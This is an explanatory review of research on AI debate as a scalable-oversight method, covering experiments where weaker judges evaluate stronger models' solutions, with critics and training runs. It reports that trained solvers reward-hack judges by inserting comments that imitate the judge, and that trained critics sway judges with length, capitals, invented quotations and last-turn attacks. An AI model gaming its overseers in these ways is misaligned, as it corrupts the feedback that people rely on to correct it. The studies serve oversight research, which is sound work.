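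The first version of these results contained a bug, which the team found after Roger commented on their forum post. He noticed that weak judges in open consultancy scored only about as well as they did alone, although they could have done better by believing the consultant. He attributed this to the judges' suspicion, which was reasonable, since nobody had told them that the consultant was arguing for its own view. The team found that their code had selected transcripts using the weak judge's preferred answer instead of the consultant's. After the correction, weak judges in open consultancy scored about as well as the strong model alone, and better than in open debate. The team posted the corrected plots within days, in July 2024.

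Roger was not surprised that open consultancy does badly when the consultant is mistaken, because he sees it as a way to find out what a model believes rather than to catch its errors. He most wanted to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it keeps arguing for what it believes or learns to pick whichever answer is easier to defend. He also suggested adding a slight reward for bad behaviour, to test whether any honesty that emerged was more than luck. The team wanted to try a version of debate in which both debaters freely choose which answer to defend and may agree.

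Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, argued in *AI 72 Denying the Future* (2024) that because Gemini 1.5 Pro was not trying to deceive anyone, a judge like Gemma could only do worse by not trusting its answer. Trusting the stronger model, he wrote, "breaks down catastrophically when you need the judge the most". He also found it odd that Kenton et al. left out computing costs. He got an estimate from the AI model Claude that debate costs 8 to 10 times as much as asking directly, before counting best-of-N or the higher price of larger debaters.

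One of the paper's authors replied that both objections treat debate as a way to answer questions, when the aim is to train models. A developer would therefore need to run debates only during training. The author also thought Mowshowitz had overstated his claim about trust, because honest models make mistakes and a good protocol could in theory expose them. The reply deals well with the cost of using a trained model, though the team had not yet estimated the cost of training one. On trust, the corrected figures support Mowshowitz on average accuracy, but his warning about when trust breaks down is also the best reason to care that debate caught more errors.

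### Could debate research make things worse?

A commenter on the forum post objected more broadly that research on debate would probably produce a method that seems to work and then fails catastrophically before it produces one that works. Developers who feel safer may take risks they would otherwise avoid, such as trusting their systems in unfamiliar situations or not pushing for stronger precautions. The research could therefore increase the danger even if it removed some ways for AI to fail.

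Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, thought this argument would count against almost any safety work. He noted that seat belts reduced deaths, though he guessed their designers had not worried much about drivers becoming reckless. The commenter replied that AI differs because people can build it without understanding it, and a single failure may be impossible to recover from. Perceived risk could then fall much further than real risk, with no series of smaller accidents to correct the mistake. Shah doubted that perceived risk had much effect on behaviour. He expected companies to push ahead at nearly the same speed even if all work on building AI safely stopped tomorrow. He also put the chance of a complete ban on frontier AI research below 5%, so he did not think work on debate was displacing a stronger, achievable measure.

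They eventually traced their disagreement to a different assumption. The commenter believed that catastrophe was very likely without an impressive degree of international coordination, whatever technical work people did in the time available. Shah agreed that if this were true, debate research would look harmful because it weakens the will to coordinate, but he did not share the assumption, and no experiment on debate could settle it. The worry about false confidence is still a practical reason to report failures on closed tasks as prominently as successes on hidden-text tasks, as Kenton and colleagues did.

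### Why the authors remained hopeful

Kenton and colleagues described their findings as weakly promising, because debate consistently beat consultancy and was better at exposing the stronger model's errors. They also suspected that the comparison with the judge alone was biased against debate. Developers train models to answer questions directly, and choose training methods partly by how well models do on question-answering benchmarks, whereas judging a debate is a less familiar task. Training the judge on debates might therefore help debate outperform the judge alone. Radhakrishnan's 2023 experiment offers a little support, since training the judge raised accuracy there, although on a hidden-text task.

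The debaters had not been trained to debate either. Models trained to win might learn to use the later rounds to rebut an opponent's case, which the prompted models did without visible benefit. On the other hand, the models' earlier training in honesty may have made debate look more effective than it is, as it may have in Khan and colleagues' experiments. The team then trained the models and published the results in 2026.

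Julian Michael, who had led the 2023 experiments with human debaters, drew a similar lesson in a late 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He called the DeepMind results "a little bit disappointing" and said that models were not yet very good at debating or judging. He expected that debate would need as much human feedback and investment as ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback already gets before it could compete. He also found a flaw in the more encouraging evidence from Khan and colleagues. The model judge in their consultancy experiments agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time, so the fall in accuracy with more persuasive consultants may partly reflect an unusually gullible judge.

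Michael also pointed out that all these experiments measure whether the supervisor becomes more accurate, but the goal is to make the model more truthful. Judging is harder in training than when one answer is right and the other wrong, because a model may propose two wrong answers to a hard question. The judge's preference between them still has to push the model in the right direction.

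## When debate helps a weaker judge, and what training the debaters does

In most of the 2026 experiments, a model proposes its own answer instead of defending an assigned one, and the judge decides whether that answer is correct. Two of the experiments also train the debaters.

### Prompted debaters, with nothing hidden

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule behind some example grids. The stronger model in each pairing writes a solution. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. The two copies argue for two rounds, and a weaker judge from the same model family, which can see the problem and the solution, decides whether the solution is correct. The paper mainly compares debate with open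 consultancy, which leaves out the critic.

Most of the solutions are right, so a judge who approved everything would get a respectable accuracy. Elasky and colleagues therefore report *macro-F1*, the average of two scores, one for how precisely and completely the judge identifies correct solutions and the other for how precisely and completely it identifies incorrect ones. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves them all has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of 0.378.

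Debate beat consultancy on three of the five pairings, by 0.07 to 0.16, and made no difference on the other two. On those three, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than with consultancy, and rejected about as many of the right ones.

The team's forum post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds olympiad-level maths problems. It also gives the judge's score when it saw only the solution, with no arguments from anyone:

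| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
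| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

With gpt-oss as the judge on maths, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, which Elasky and colleagues count as a success for debate. But the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution. The consultant's arguments had lowered its score, and adding a critic only brought it back to about where it started. The smallest Qwen judge did worse on maths with either format than with no arguments. Debate beat the judge alone by 0.15 to 0.19 in three of the eight rows, and slightly in a fourth.

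In a comment on the post, Julian Michael suspected that the metric favoured debate. Of two judges who guess blindly, macro-F1 gives a lower score to the one who nearly always gives the same verdict, and consultancy tends to make judges approve too often. Elasky and colleagues calculated the size of this effect for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Judges who approved at random, but as often as the real ones, would have scored 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a gap of about 0.01. The actual gap was 0.14. They also tried Youden's J, which is the share of correct solutions the judge approves minus the share of wrong ones it approves, and is zero for any random guesser. All five gains over consultancy remained significant. Plain accuracy also rose, by 2.5 to 10.9 points, so the choice of metric does not explain the results.

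In the paper's five pairings, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. The three judges that benefited did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct debate verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy but only 31% in debate, where it tended to summarise what the critic had written. Both conditions held or failed together in every pairing, so the experiment can't show which one matters. The successful pairings also had the most capable models, and Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis about why debate helped.

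Some of their own figures cast doubt on how much the judge checked the critic's claims. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop is because critics make more mistakes on harder questions, but the team suspects that the judge was largely accepting what the critic said without checking it. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score was also within 0.03 of the critic's. Rebuttals added nothing, as in the 2024 experiments, and a single critique worked as well as a full debate.

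This makes Michael's other objection more serious. He thought a critic that is free to agree was just a "scaffolded grader", and that scalable oversight needs tests in which the debaters are real opponents. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side so that the comparison with open consultancy would be fair, and they want to train debaters in both adversarial and cooperative versions. But if a judge mostly copies a reliable critic, a developer could use the critic's verdict without the judge. The judge is needed when nobody can trust the critic, and this experiment did not test that case.

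### Human judges, and the test from 2024

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, kept the opposing debaters and used both people and models as judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. About half the judges began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Each judge chose a statement, read a three-round debate and chose again.

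Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy did not help (51.25% before and 48.75% after). This is some of the best evidence that debate between models can improve on people's unaided judgement when there is no hidden text. But the result is modest, since 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debaters' advantage was also mainly that they knew facts the judges did not, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people can follow reasoning that is too hard for them.

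Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues ran more than 40 experiments with model judges, so a few results near the 0.05 threshold would be unsurprising even if debate had no effect. These two judges also knew most of the answers beforehand, so they had less room to improve than the human participants.

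The grid puzzles come closest to the test Valentine set in 2024, in which a much stronger model debates before a weaker judge that can see all the information. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 62.5% of the puzzles by itself and Gemini 3 Flash 12.5%; Claude Opus 4.6 solves 60.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 28.8%. Both weaker models were much better at recognising a correct solution with debate than with the solution alone. Debate therefore passed, but the test covered about 120 puzzles and used a critic with no incentive to mislead. Results were mixed on code and maths, where the judges were closer to the debaters in ability.

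### The first gains from training

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. Radhakrishnan's attempt in 2023 had found no clear effect. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the hidden-text questions from QuALITY. At each turn, the model wrote two versions of its speech, continued the debate from both, and was trained to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had first trained on human verdicts so that it would not just agree with whoever was speaking.

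Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points during debate training, but did not rise when the team trained consultants in a similar way. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the trained consultants seemed to quote less and repeated themselves more. Rebuttals again contributed little, as the judge scored 77% with debates and 75% with speeches from two opposing consultants who had never seen each other's arguments.

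### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

That experiment still assigned the answers and hid the text. Google DeepMind removed both features in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The abbreviation stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model, rather than a person, rates the answers. One model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, plays both the solver and the critic, with a different prompt for each role. A round of training works like this:

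1. The solver reads a competition-style maths question, reasons in private and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the question, the solution and the critique. It votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
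5. Training adjusts the model in both roles. The judge is frozen, so it never changes.

The team used maths because it has true answers, which let them measure whether the solver was really improving. They did not use those answers in the training. The judge model gets 66.7% of the held-out questions right when it answers them itself. The solver starts slightly below that score and soon passes it, so for most of the training a weaker model is supervising a stronger one.

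Kenton and colleagues compared this with two other ways of training the solver. In one, the same judge rated the solutions without a critic, and the solver learned to hack the reward. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It filled its solutions with comments that imitated the judge or a critic. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of solutions contained such comments, and by 60% nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

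With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed there, and the judge's verdicts remained a good guide to the truth for much longer. The third method rewarded the solver for matching the true answers, which a developer could not do on the tasks debate is meant for. It reached 77.3%. The team describes debate as recovering 45% of the performance gap:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

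The percentage makes a gain of about two points sound large. But the calculation also favors training without a critic, because it uses that training's peak accuracy. Without true answers, a developer would not know when to stop and could easily train past the peak. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider it more important that accuracy held under debate than that it peaked higher, which is reasonable. However, they used a learning rate for debate that was a quarter as high, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning may have delayed some of the hacking, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak.

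### The critic hacks the judge too

Debate reduced the solver's reward hacking, but the critic also found ways to sway the judge. In early trials with no length limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every question because the judge favoured long arguments. The solver's accuracy then collapsed. The team fixed this by penalising critiques that went over a limit of between 50 and 150 words.

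Even then, the critic used bold type and capital letters and called flaws catastrophic and irrefutable. One version of its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but by the end of training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. It also learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They argue that a critic that misleads the judge does no harm if it pushes the solver towards correct work, because the developer keeps only the solver's first response after training. But they admit that their critic fell short of this ideal, and that the 150-word limit may also stop it from explaining subtle errors. Those are the errors a weak judge most needs help with.

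The judge may limit how much the debaters gain from training. Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when they trained it on true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent to give useful feedback.

They also made the judge weaker by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver hacked this judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic raised accuracy further, almost to the level of the normal judge with a critic. This is one of the few results in which a rebuttal was useful, but in these exchanges the critic invented quotations and the solver answered with accusations in capital letters.

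In another trial, the team prompted the solver to give wrong answers on purpose. Training soon overrode the prompt, and accuracy peaked at about the usual level. The team calls this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not stop so easily.

### When accuracy rises and the verdicts get worse

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and critic in a similar way but got a different result. They used Qwen3-30B for the debaters, a smaller Llama model as the weak judge, and competition maths questions from the older MATH dataset. The solver's accuracy rose throughout training and was higher than when it trained without a critic. But the judge's verdicts got worse, because the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution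 and then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

An unfair judge can still train a good solver if it rejects better solutions slightly less often than worse ones. So a model can still improve while the judge's verdicts get worse, although worsening verdicts are a bad sign for longer training.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard the questions were. The model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve nearly all of its questions and tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or a few hundred words. If so, some of the rise in accuracy may come from the solver learning to work within that limit. Kenton's team used harder questions and did not need to restrict its model this way.

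The word limit is probably part of the explanation too. DeepMind's critic was also rewarded for every rejection and spoke last in the main experiment, and it too overwhelmed the judge until the team restricted it. Wells and colleagues blame those two features for what their critic learned. They suggest penalising critiques the solver can show are spurious, or having both sides make their final statements simultaneously.

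### Does the critic need training?

Unless the critic also learns, debate is just a solver with a fixed reviewer. Kenton and colleagues briefly tried critics that did not learn and found them no better than having no critic. They concluded that the solver and critic must train together.

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), by Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment, reached a different result, using best-of-N as a stand-in for training. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 programming, formal proof and grid-puzzle questions, and 50 critiques of every solution. A weaker judge scored each combination, so the team could calculate the effect of selecting the most successful solutions, critiques or both. Adding a critic generally made the chosen solutions more accurate, but using the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones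 made no significant difference.

Both results could be right, because best-of-N only picks from several attempts at a single question. It cannot reproduce a solver that gradually learns a trick that fools the judge on every question. Gould and colleagues suspect that a stronger critic matters only once the solver has begun to exploit a prompted one, and they plan to check their method against full training runs.
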